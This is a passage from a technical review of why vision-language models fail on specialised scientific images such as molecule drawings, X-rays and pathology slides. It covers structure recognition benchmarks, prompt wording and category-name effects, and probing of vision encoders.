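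The scores are therefore poor evidence for any of the three explanations of failure. Unlike "effusion", "active" doesn't name a visible pattern, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to connect what it saw to a word. Linear probes on CLIP's features reached 0.760 on the assay split, but probes learn from labelled molecules, and labelled examples in the prompt did not consistently improve GPT-4V's or Gemini's results on these datasets.

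### Reading the structure from a drawing

In optical chemical structure recognition, a model converts a drawing of a molecule into a SMILES string or a list of atoms and bonds. An answer usually counts as correct only if the whole structure matches, so guessing scores close to zero.

Specialised models read clean molecular drawings well. Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026) report in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* that their model OCSRGlyph correctly read 93.8% of 5,719 drawings from US patents, including the marks for mirror-image forms. The model has only about 94 million parameters. Its encoder was first trained on ImageNet photographs, and the whole model was then trained on about 1.9 million molecules. It processes each drawing at 384 pixels, less than half of MedGemma's 896, so these drawings don't need a high resolution to be legible.

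Of the 344 remaining wrong answers, 196 connected the atoms incorrectly, 136 had the right connections but the wrong spatial arrangement, and 12 were not valid SMILES. Accuracy was near 90% after training on ordinary collections of molecules, and most of the later improvement came from adding more molecules with wedge marks.

Drawings in recent research papers are much harder. For *MolRecBench-Wild* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues collected 5,029 drawings from 820 chemistry papers. Some have coloured backgrounds, blur or arrows across the molecule. Others include bonds to metals or circles that stand for groups of atoms. The table shows the percentage of structures that each of six models, out of the 18 tested, read correctly. The simplified graph is a list of atoms and common types of bond.

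| Model | Type | SMILES | Simplified graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | Specialist | 41.1 | 34.5 |
| MolGrapher | Specialist | 20.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 30.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | General | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | General | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Distribution shift also affects specialised models. MolGrapher scores over 90% on older sets of drawings, mostly from patents, but got only 20.3% of these drawings right, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on these drawings probably understate accuracy on a typical paper, because Yang and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of difficulties evenly. About 93% of the drawings have at least one of the 37 difficulties on their list.

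Some errors are matters of convention. Chemists often draw a benzene ring with alternating single and double bonds, although all six bonds are alike. In one example, Gemini labelled them all "aromatic", which is chemically correct, but the graph scoring counted this as wrong because it didn't match the drawing. Such cases may partly explain why Gemini's graph score is much lower than its SMILES score.

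Yang and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering have a clear advantage. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a reasoning model, but InternVL3.5, which they class as lacking explicit reasoning, beat the other four reasoning models on SMILES. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Andonian and colleagues tested newer models on Markush structures, which patents use to claim a whole family of molecules. The drawing shows a shared framework with labels such as "R1" at the places that vary. In a drawing of heptane-1,6-diol, for example, a chemist could replace one OH with "R1" and specify that R1 may be OH, chlorine or bromine. The model must write an extended form of SMILES that records these labels as well as the atoms.

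| Test set | Drawings | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | MarkushGlyph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP5-M | 878 | 5.5% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| M2S | 103 | 1.9% | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| USPTO-Markush | 74 | 0.0% | 20.3% | 59.5% |

Most of Claude's original shortfall against GPT-5.6 Sol came from the format of its answers rather than from misreading the drawings. Adding a short description of the output format to the prompt raised Claude's score on IP5-M from 5.5% to 25.9% with the same drawings. The description slightly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because that model already used a standard notation.

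MarkushGlyph is a vision-language model that Andonian and colleagues made by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on about 263,000 examples. Only 13,158 of these showed ordinary molecules, yet the model read 69.0% of the ordinary patent drawings correctly, or 81.3% if mirror-image errors are ignored. A small general-purpose model can therefore learn much of this skill from suitable examples, though MarkushGlyph is still much less accurate than OCSRGlyph.

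The scoring rule in the table is lenient in one respect. It checks that every required label is present but ignores extra ones, and it can miss labels in the wrong places. Andonian and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, which requires a single one-to-one matching *m* between the atoms of the two structures. For all atoms *a* and *b*, the matching must satisfy:

$$\text{label}(a) = \text{label}(m(a)) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{bond}(a, b) = \text{bond}(m(a), m(b))$$

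In one example, a prediction swapped R1 and R2 on a symmetrical framework and added a bracket that wasn't in the reference. It passed the lenient rule but failed the strict one. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on IP5-M fell from 26.3% to 21.2%, and MarkushGlyph's fell from 58.2% to 52.1%. But Claude's score on M2S rose from 1.9% to 6.8%, so the strict rule also accepts some answers that the lenient one rejects.

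In these July 2026 results, general models read some complex drawings without error but made errors in most. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may do better. The results don't show whether the encoder missed a bond or the language model made a mistake while writing a long string.

### Spectra and microscope images

When a model misinterprets other kinds of scientific image, it can also be hard to tell whether it misread the image or lacked the knowledge to interpret it. A spectrum, for example, is a graph of how a substance responds to different kinds of light or other radiation. In an infrared spectrum of heptane-1,6-diol, the OH groups would produce a broad dip at around 3,300 on the horizontal axis. To identify the groups, a model has to read that position from the graph and know that it indicates OH.

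*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) introduced MaCBench, a benchmark of tasks from several stages of scientific work, including extracting information from papers, recognising laboratory equipment, judging safety, and interpreting crystal structures and spectra. Some of its images come from patents, and the researchers made others from scratch, which reduces the risk that models saw them in training. The tasks require different mixtures of reading and knowledge, so a single average score would be hard to interpret.

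Giving a model the same content as text can help to separate errors in reading the image from gaps in knowledge. If a model identifies 80% of substances from a list of the positions and depths of the dips, but only 50% from the graphs, it can identify from text most of the substances it gets wrong from the graphs, so the main problem is reading them. If it scores 50% in both forms, better reading alone would probably not help much.

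For DrugOOD, the equivalent test would name the protein and give each molecule once as a drawing and once as SMILES. Scores near 0.5 in both forms would suggest that the drawing was not the main obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because SMILES can also be hard to interpret. For example, the oxygens in heptane-1,6-diol look adjacent in the string, so a model might do worse with the string even if it had read the drawing correctly.

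Microscope images are harder to convert into text. The questions in MicroVQA are about biological research, and models can partly answer them without the images. A wrong answer could mean that a model didn't recognise a cell structure or didn't understand the experiment. An expert could describe each image for the model, but would already have decided which details matter. A higher score with the description would show that the model benefits from the expert's interpretation, but not necessarily that it had failed to see those details itself.

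## Misreading the question

A model may fail through semantic misreading, which means misunderstanding the question or the category names. This is plausible with specialised datasets because they often use technical names. For example, the skin lesion dataset HAM10000 calls moles "melanocytic nevi". A model that learned about moles from ordinary web pages might recognise one in a photograph but not choose that name.

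Jang, Lee and colleagues point out in *MedLayBench-V* (2026) that medical models learn mostly from professional literature. These models may therefore link a pattern on an X-ray to "pneumothorax" but not to its everyday name, "collapsed lung".

A model can misread a question when the dataset gives a familiar word a special meaning. The WILDS version of Camelyon17 labels each patch by its centre, so a model that answers "tumour" when the only cancer is at the edge is marked wrong.

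### Explaining the categories

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models were misreading the question by writing a longer prompt for each specialised dataset. Each prompt introduces the dataset and the task, then describes what each category looks like. For example, the HAM10000 prompt describes melanocytic nevi as uniform, round, brown moles. If models had failed because they didn't know the terms, these descriptions should have raised their scores.

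The researchers report negligible improvements and conclude that misreading is probably not the main problem. Some of their printed averages don't match the individual scores. When recalculated, the averages for eight of the ten models changed by less than 5 points with the longer prompts, but MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4 did much worse. GPT-4's average fell from 0.426 to 0.198.

Part of that fall may reflect a change of model. For GPT-4 and Gemini, the long-prompt scores in the CVPR version match those in the 2024 version, which tested the older GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. The CVPR version therefore seems to compare the older models' long-prompt scores with the newer models' short-prompt scores. The table takes both sets of scores from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 version, so it compares each model with itself.

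| Dataset | GPT-4V, short | GPT-4V, long | Gemini, short | Gemini, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.462 | 0.430 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| HAM10000 | 0.530 | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| NIH-Chest | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.104 |
| XCOVFour | 0.239 | 0.100 | 0.390 | 0.427 |
| CT-XCOV | 0.432 | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.697 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 0.421 | 0.050 | 0.522 | 0.534 |
| DrugOOD, scaffold | 0.441 | 0.023 | 0.505 | 0.506 |
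| DrugOOD, size | 0.432 | 0.060 | 0.499 | 0.528 |
| DrugOOD, protein | 0.430 | 0.295 | 0.489 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.383 | 0.198 | 0.433 | 0.470 |

GPT-4V's accuracy still fell by almost half, and nearly four-fifths of the drop came from the molecular datasets. It scored 0.023 on the scaffold split, although there are only two categories. The most likely reason, as with kosmos-2's zeros, is that most of its answers were unusable. If half of the usable answers were right, fewer than 5% of its answers were usable.

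A change in the answer format may have contributed. The published long prompts omit the short prompt's request for a confidence score and reasoning. GPT-4V could respond to the short prompt by choosing a category and reporting low confidence, but with the long prompts it could express doubt only by departing from the format, for example by declining to answer. Because the experiment changed both the information in the prompt and the format of the answer, it is not possible to separate the two effects from the scores.

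In some cases the descriptions may have helped. Gemini's accuracy on the COVID-19 CT images rose from 0.498 to 0.697. Even with only 100 images, the higher score would be about four standard deviations above chance. LLaVA's accuracy on HAM10000 rose from 0.363 to 0.621. The prompt may have helped LLaVA connect "melanocytic nevi" with moles, or LLaVA may just have given that answer more often. Giving that answer every time would score even higher if the sample had the same mix of categories as the full dataset. Accuracy for each category would help distinguish these possibilities.

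Some descriptions also fit the images poorly. The Camelyon17 prompt describes the distinct outer and inner regions of a normal lymph node, which a small patch of tissue would not show. The HAM10000 prompt describes melanomas as larger than a pencil eraser, but size is hard to judge from a magnified photograph. The NIH-Chest prompt describes infiltration, atelectasis, pneumonia, oedema and consolidation all in terms of whiteness, cloudiness or density, so a model could interpret the prompt correctly and still be unable to tell these findings apart.

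### Questions about the prompt

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may also have failed to improve results because models can't use it, so they tested directly whether models understood the prompts. For Camelyon17, XCOVFour and DrugOOD, GPT-4o wrote three questions about each short prompt and ten about each long one. Other models answered with the prompt and an image available, and GPT-4o graded their answers from 0 to 10.

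Gemini 1.5 averaged between 9.1 and 10 on each set of questions, and Qwen2-VL between 9.0 and 10. When the researchers shuffled each model's answers among the questions, the averages fell to between 1.3 and 3.0. The researchers conclude that the models understood the prompts. They also report that changing the order of the categories had no significant effect on accuracy.

GPT-2, a text-only language model from 2019, averaged between 3.3 and 6.7 on the same test. It had no training in following instructions, but it may have earned marks by repeating relevant phrases from the prompt. A model can therefore get partial credit with little understanding. The study lists no comprehension scores for GPT-4, whose accuracy fell sharply with the long prompts.

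Even a perfect score shows only that a model can find information in its prompt. The NIH-Chest prompt describes an effusion as fluid in the pleural space that appears as a whitish area at the base of the lung. A person with no medical training could answer a question by copying that line and still not recognise an effusion on an X-ray.

The test is good evidence that Gemini and Qwen2-VL understood the task, but not that they already knew what the categories looked like. A stricter test would remove the descriptions and ask the model to describe each category from memory. If the model described an effusion correctly but still missed effusions on X-rays, misreading the question would be a less likely explanation than weak visual features or mapping failure.

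### Two names for the same bird

A more direct test is to change a category's name and leave everything else the same. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The captions used either a species' scientific name, such as *Lepus timidus*, or its common name, "mountain hare". Some captions also included descriptions written by GPT-4, such as the colour of a bird's tail. The table shows accuracy in percent for the larger of the two models tested.

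| Dataset | Scientific name | With description | Common name | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (200 birds) | 6.92 | 10.44 | 76.27 | 76.30 |
| Aves (200 birds) | 11.10 | 12.50 | 59.00 | 59.90 |
| iNat (810 species of many kinds) | 9.21 | 10.15 | 20.17 | 20.04 |
| Flowers102 (102 flowers) | 77.28 | 78.53 | 73.49 | 74.67 |

On CUB200, replacing scientific names with common names raised accuracy elevenfold with the same images and encoder. The visual features must therefore have contained enough information to tell most of the birds apart, and the scientific names caused the low accuracy.

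Adding descriptions to the scientific names raised OpenCLIP's accuracy on CUB200 by only 3.5 points. Someone who ran only this test could have wrongly concluded that the names were not the problem. This weakens the argument from the long prompts in the CVPR study. But GPT-4 and Gemini may make better use of descriptions, because their language models are far more capable than OpenCLIP's text encoder.

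Parashar and colleagues attribute the poor results to scientific names missing from LAION-400M, OpenCLIP's training data. Only 468 of the 810 scientific names in iNat appear there. But 190 of the 200 names in CUB200 appear, almost the same share as the 98 of 102 in Flowers102, where accuracy was 77%. Whether a name appears therefore can't explain the difference in accuracy between CUB200 and Flowers102. How often it appears alongside suitable photographs may matter more. Gardeners often use Latin names, which might help with flowers.

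These results could reflect either misreading or mapping failure. A model misreads the name *Lepus timidus* if it can't identify it as the mountain hare. Mapping fails when the model can translate the name but doesn't choose it for a photograph of the animal. Researchers can ask a language model for the translation, but OpenCLIP can't answer questions. When Parashar and colleagues asked GPT-4 about *Ponana citrina*, an insect, it could not describe the species even in text, so at least some of these gaps come from misreading the name.

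### Synonyms and phrasing in medicine

Synonyms seem to matter less for chest X-rays. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had GPT-4 reword yes/no questions about X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-5-mini then removed rewordings that could change the correct answer. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed the models' answers in 6% to 8% of cases. Each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so synonyms could shift overall accuracy by at most about 8 points.

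The form of the question mattered more. Rewording "Is there X?" as "Can X be identified?" or something similar changed 25% to 35% of answers. Some of these changes may not be misunderstandings, since a cautious reader might take the second wording to require clearer evidence.

Most of the models in this test were medical, but general models also changed their answers. On 500 questions from the American dataset, GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19.3% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22.8%. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary set of questions would give, because Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the questions on which models most often changed their answers.

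Consistent answers don't prove that a model understands the question, because it may be ignoring the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, rewording the question changed 9.4% of answers from the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma and 18.2% from the 4-billion-parameter version. But when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. The larger model's greater consistency may come partly from relying more on the text.

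Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the effect to the language model. They studied 158 cases in which rewording changed the smaller MedGemma's answer, and found an internal feature whose activity varied with the phrasing. Removing its contribution fully reversed 15% of the changes. Holding the feature at a fixed level reduced the rate of changed answers by 31%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

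Wording had larger effects on some pathology models. In *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design*, Sharma, Alagha and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 3,507 slides of digestive tissue. They used three terms, which are not exact synonyms, to ask about abnormal growth that can precede cancer. Quilt-Net did best with "dysplasia", Quilt-LLaVA with "atypia" and CONCH with "precancerous".

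More detailed instructions could also make models perform worse. When asked whether tissue was cancerous, Quilt-Net had an AUROC of 0.758. A longer prompt told it to act as an expert pathologist and choose between "Invasive" and "Non-Invasive", and its AUROC fell to 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. CONCH's fell from 0.935 to 0.736, while Quilt-LLaVA's hardly changed. The prompts differ in length, role and category names, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drops. But Quilt-Net's result shows that wording alone can make a model score near chance on a medical image task that it can do with a different prompt.

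### Answers at the wrong level of detail

When a prompt doesn't list the categories, a model also has to infer how specific its answer should be. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 open models "What type of object is in this image?" On two datasets of specific car and aircraft types, the answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision never contained the exact label. Yet a language model acting as judge accepted 76.7% of those answers. An answer such as "car" is correct but doesn't identify the type of car.

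Naming the subject in the question, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones. In those cases, the model could name the specific category, but the original question had not prompted it to. Adding "Be specific" instead made every model perform worse because it led to more wrong answers. Many of the general answers therefore probably reflect a lack of knowledge or recognition rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

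The CVPR study avoids this problem by listing the categories, but some models score higher without a list. On ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL scored 63.9% when choosing from a list and 68.7% when answering freely. InternVL3.5 did better with the list, scoring 64.1% compared with 59.2%.

Changing the rest of the prompt can affect accuracy even when the question and options stay the same. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 prompts on ten models and found that accuracy could vary by up to 15%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive to the prompt than the open models, and did worse when they had to reply with only the letter of an option. Most prompts had smaller effects. On MMStar, a test of questions about single images, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt and averaged 55.5% across the prompts, excluding the highest and lowest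 scores.

Wording can lower a model's score without causing it to misread the question. When one prompt told models to act like a careless student who overlooks visual details, the accuracy of the two commercial models fell by about half, presumably because they followed the instruction. Unclear instructions about the answer format can also lower scores, even for newer models, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8 on the patent drawings.

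### How much of the failure wording can explain

In the CVPR study, the effect of wording depends on the dataset. For the COVID-19 CT images, the longer prompt closed almost half the gap between Gemini's original score of 0.498 and the specialised system's 0.930. It may have helped by explaining the categories or by changing the answer format. GPT-4V improved on the same images, but only to 0.534, about the level of guessing.

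On Camelyon17, none of the ten models scored above 0.575 with the longer prompt, while the specialised system scored 0.948. "Normal" and "tumour" are common words, so unfamiliar names probably did not cause this failure. The rule about the centre of the patch could explain some errors if the researchers used the WILDS version, but probably not scores this close to chance.

The effect of synonyms, at most about 8 points, is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points between Gemini and the specialised system on XCOVFour's chest X-rays. The comparison is rough because the synonym test used different models and yes/no questions. Changes in phrasing had larger effects than synonyms, but the longer XCOVFour prompt raised Gemini's accuracy by less than 4 points.

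Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of failure on Camelyon17 or XCOVFour. However, Zhang and colleagues tried only one longer prompt per dataset, and a better one might have helped more. The case against misreading is weaker for HAM10000, which has some of the most technical category names. The longer prompt explained those names, but models still had to use them in their answers. Replacing "melanocytic nevi" with "moles" in an otherwise unchanged prompt, and measuring accuracy separately for each category, would test for misreading more directly.

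## What the vision encoder captures

Weak visual features might explain the failures on Camelyon17 and XCOVFour if misreading the question doesn't. Researchers check for weak features by training small classifiers, called probes, on the encoder's frozen output.

### The case that the features are good enough

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's features for seven datasets. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V, and with the best earlier result the study lists.

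| Dataset | Probe on CLIP | CLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-XCOV | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.432 | 0.930 |
| XCOVFour | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.431 | 0.239 | 0.955 |
| NIH-Chest | 0.740 | 0.050 | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.294 |
| HAM10000 | 0.840 | 0.219 | 0.363 | 0.530 | 0.965 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 0.760 | 0.292 | 0.623 | 0.421 | 0.821 |
| DrugOOD, size | 0.771 | 0.308 | 0.623 | 0.432 | 0.714 |
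| Fmow | 1.000 | 0.211 | 0.148 | 0.220 | 0.380 |

The probes did better than all three models on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features can distinguish the categories and are unlikely to be the bottleneck.

LLaVA is the most direct comparison because it gets its visual features from CLIP's encoder. It received the same features the probe did, yet it did no better than guessing on the COVID-19 CT images. The same argument applies to GPT-4V only if its undisclosed encoder is at least as good as CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues write that probes on the encoders of open models did about as well as those on CLIP, but their results table lists only CLIP.

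*Blinded by Language* reports a similar pattern on other benchmarks. It finds that vision-language models are 10% to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognising objects, though better at tasks such as counting.

### Problems with the probe scores

The comparison with zero-shot CLIP makes the probes' results look stronger than they are. CLIP's score of 0.292 on the DrugOOD assay split is well below chance, perhaps because of a scoring error. The probe's 0.760 is 47 points above CLIP's score but only 26 points above the chance level of 0.5. Unlike the models they were compared with, the probes were also trained on labelled images.

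The probes beat the earlier best result on four of the seven datasets, which is a more serious concern. A linear rule applied to a general-purpose encoder's output should rarely outperform systems built for the task, so the probes may have had an easier test. Zhang and colleagues mention "unseen test data", but when describing the probe they don't say how many images they used or how they divided them. The dataset descriptions in the first version give the full size of many datasets, but not the number of images used for the probes.

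The perfect score on Fmow is the clearest reason for caution. The first version gives Fmow 63 categories, including "false detection", and a linear rule is very unlikely to sort satellite images into so many categories without error. The probe may have used only a few categories and a small sample. Fmow also has several images of many sites, taken on different dates, so a random split could put images of the same airport in both the training and test sets.

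Testing on the training images by mistake would also produce a perfect score. CLIP's vectors here have 768 numbers, and a linear rule on them can perfectly fit almost any set of up to 769 images, even if the labels are random.

The categories for NIH-Chest are also unclear. The first version says the dataset has 14 disease labels, but the prompt lists 20 findings. GPT-4V scored 0.692 without examples in the study's in-context experiment, which divided the categories into two groups. If the probe's 0.740 comes from a similar task, its lead over GPT-4V is 5 points instead of 68. NIH-Chest also has more than three X-rays per patient on average, so a random split would put many patients in both the training and test sets.

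The DrugOOD scores are hard to reconcile with those of the specialist model. The graph network of Ji and colleagues receives the exact structures, yet on a balanced sample it would correctly classify an estimated 66% of molecules from new experiments. For new molecules from familiar experiments, the estimate is 81%. The probe's 76% is therefore more plausible if its training and test molecules came from the same experiments. If the sample instead had DrugOOD's usual 88% of active molecules, the probe did worse than a program that always answers "active".

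If the HAM10000 sample had the dataset's usual class proportions, always answering "mole" would score about 0.67. The probe's 0.840 would then be a much smaller improvement over that baseline than over CLIP's 0.219.

A probe may also succeed by using something other than the disease. Zech and colleagues could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly from the image, and a probe can learn the same shortcut if different categories come from different sources. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tests 47 encoders for traces of how images were taken and processed. Some of its tests use 730 pairs of photographs that show the same scene taken with two types of camera, so a probe that can tell the two photographs apart must be using traces of the camera. For medical images, testing the probe on a hospital that supplied none of its training data would be a stronger check.

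The table also omits Camelyon17, so the probes provide no evidence about one of the failures that most needs explaining.

### Do larger versions of CLIP do better?

Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP models of several sizes on DomainNet, TerraInc, OfficeHome, NICO++ and SVIRO. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size, and it fell noticeably on TerraInc's images of wild animals and SVIRO's images of car interiors. They infer that a larger encoder may not be enough to improve generalisation in specialised fields.

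None of the five datasets contains medical or molecular images, so applying the findings to such images is a large extrapolation. The researchers chose the datasets partly to reduce the risk that CLIP had trained on similar images, but Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that CLIP's web-scale training data may cover many existing benchmarks. They use 33 datasets with measured unfamiliarity in their own tests, along with versions of CLIP that they have made "forget" some kinds of image.

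Zero-shot accuracy also depends on how well the captions fit. One of TerraInc's categories is "empty", for pictures with no animal, and one of SVIRO's is "everyday object". Few web captions would describe a photograph in those words. CLIP scored 0.133 on TerraInc in the main test, slightly below chance, so a decline there may reflect poor captions more than poor features. Training a probe on each size of encoder would distinguish between these explanations.

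### Fourteen medical models, probed layer by layer

In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) blame the encoder for medical models' poor image classification. They studied 14 open medical models with 2 billion to 35 billion parameters, including versions of MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The models had to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant, detect COVID-19 in CT images, and detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Even after fine-tuning on each dataset, the models generally did worse than the average of 23 conventional image classifiers.

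To find out where the information was lost, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the encoder, connector and language model. Each probe was a small two-layer network, which can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. They summarised the results for each component in a feature health score:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{end}} \times \left(1 + \ln\frac{P_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}\,P_{\text{min}}}}\right) \times \exp\left(-0.2\,\frac{\text{total change}}{P_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

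*P*_start and *P*_end are the probe's accuracy at the component's first and last layers, and *P*_min is its lowest accuracy at any layer. Total change is the sum of the sizes of all rises and falls in accuracy between neighbouring layers. The middle factor raises the score when accuracy improves, and the last factor lowers it when accuracy is unstable.

For MedGemma 1.5 4B on chest X-rays, the encoder's *P*_end is 69.87 and its score is 64.13, so the middle and last factors together multiply the accuracy by 0.918. If accuracy had ended where it started and never gone lower, the middle factor would be 1 and the last factor would be 0.918, which corresponds to about 30 points of rises and falls.

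The score can mislead because starting at a lower accuracy raises it. Suppose two encoders both end at 80% accuracy. One stays at 80% throughout and scores 80, while the other climbs steadily from 60% and scores 98, although its output is no more informative. The first MedGemma 4B scores 117 on the ultrasound images. Connectors have few layers in which accuracy can change, so their scores tend to stay close to plain accuracy. Zhu and colleagues observe that scores vary more for encoders and language models than for connectors, and infer that those two are the main bottlenecks. The formula may produce part of that difference.

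The next table shows plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret, for MedGemma 1.5 4B, in percent. The last column comes from training the encoder as a classifier, without the language model. The published table gives 85.22% for X-rays and 89.10% for CT in that column, but these appear to be swapped. The other accuracies fit test sets of 203 CT images and 624 X-rays, and the two figures correspond to whole numbers of images only when reversed (173 of 203 CT images and 556 of 624 X-rays).

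| Dataset | Probe on the encoder | Whole model, fine-tuned | Encoder trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 86.00 | 89.33 | 93.33 |
| Chest CT | 81.28 | 83.74 | 85.22 |
| Chest X-ray | 69.87 | 70.03 | 89.10 |

On the X-rays, the probe got 436 images right and the fine-tuned model got 437. ShizhenGPT-7B-VL shows the same pattern, with 74.52% for the probe, 73.72% for the whole model and 88.30% for the directly trained encoder. Once the language model had learned from labelled examples, it did about as well as a probe on the same encoder, and the encoder's features seem to have limited both. The directly trained encoders scored much higher, which shows that the X-rays contained enough information to do better.

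In the CVPR study, the probes were trained on labels and the models were not, so the gap between them could mostly reflect the missing training. Mapping failure could explain why a model without that training does worse than the probe, while weak features explain why the probe does worse than an encoder trained for the task.

The two studies report similar results on the CT images, which appear to be largely the same collection. Zhang and colleagues' probe scored 83.0% with CLIP's features, and Zhu and colleagues' probes scored 81.28% with MedGemma 1.5 and 79.80% with ShizhenGPT. This agreement makes the CT result the most credible in the CVPR study's table. The objection about shared patients still applies, since the 349 COVID-19 images come from only 216 people.

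On the standard test set of 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without, MedGemma 4B's accuracy of 70.51% and F1 score of 80.91% imply that it caught every pneumonia case but also reported pneumonia in 184 healthy children. Pneumonia is more common in the training images (about 74%) than in the test images (62.5%), and this label shift may have encouraged false alarms. If the probes also over-report pneumonia, some of their errors come from a badly placed threshold rather than missing information.

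Zhu and colleagues blame the weak features on training that rewards generating text, which they contrast with the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers. But next-token training also uses a cross-entropy loss, and the experiments differ in other ways. The team fine-tuned the whole vision-language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If the directly trained encoders had no such restriction, that could explain some of their advantage. Including the encoder in the LoRA training raised accuracy in some of six comparisons and lowered it in others, always by less than 5 points.

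Probe accuracy hardly changed across the connector, which seems mainly to convert vectors from one length to another. Zhu and colleagues list information loss in the connector as one of four ways the models fail, but their own curves don't support this well. The language models varied more. In some, probe accuracy dropped at the first layer and then recovered, while in others it stayed level or declined. The written answers were sometimes more accurate than the last probe and sometimes less.

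### Different images, nearly the same vector

An encoder can miss differences that are obvious to people, and CLIP's training helps to explain why. Its image encoder is trained to match each picture to its own caption among thousands of others in a batch. Suppose one photograph shows a dog facing left, another shows it facing right, and both are captioned "a dog on the beach". Recording the direction would not help the encoder match either photograph to its caption. The general subject is usually enough, because few other captions in the batch will mention a dog on a beach.

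In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two photo collections for pairs of images that CLIP encodes as similar but DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, encodes as different. They looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which means the two vectors are less than about 18 degrees apart in CLIP and more than 53 degrees apart in DINOv2.

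Tong and colleagues used these "CLIP-blind pairs" to build a test called MMVP, which has 150 pairs and one question per image. The questions are simple, such as whether a dog faces left or right or whether a truck's door is open. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

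"Eyes Wide Shut?" sorts the visual differences that CLIP misses into nine types, including direction, counting, text and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use a CLIP encoder, tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to models built on it, although each correlation is based on only nine data points.

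CLIP still has this weakness with spatial changes. *Same Space or Not* (2026) shows an encoder four views, one of which contradicts the others, and picks the view whose vector is least similar to the rest. With nine CLIP encoders, this method picked the contradictory view between 19.0% and 21.7% of the time, where chance is 25%. When the contradiction was that two objects had been swapped, accuracy was below 10%, presumably because a swap leaves the contents of the scene unchanged.

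### What LLaVA can read from CLIP's encoder

An encoder can give two images similar vectors and still preserve the difference between them. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's vision encoder with its weights frozen. In one test, an object is to the left of another in one photograph and to the right of it in a second, and the model matches each photograph to a caption. CLIP matched 49.0% of the photographs correctly but got both right in 1.9% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 got both right in 93.2% of pairs.

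CLIP's odd combination of scores follows from how it chooses. It picks the "left" caption if

$$z \cdot (w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{right}}) > 0$$

where *z* is the image's vector and the *w*s are the vectors of the two captions. If both photographs have nearly the same *z*, they usually get the same caption, so one answer is right and the other is wrong. The text encoder can also cause this failure. If it gives the two captions almost the same vector, the difference in brackets is close to zero and contains little information about left and right.

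CLIP bases its choice on a single summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA receives 576 patch vectors. Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector. It scored 8.7% on the left–right pairs, compared with 68.9% for an otherwise similar version that received all the patch vectors. Much of the spatial detail must therefore be in the patch vectors.

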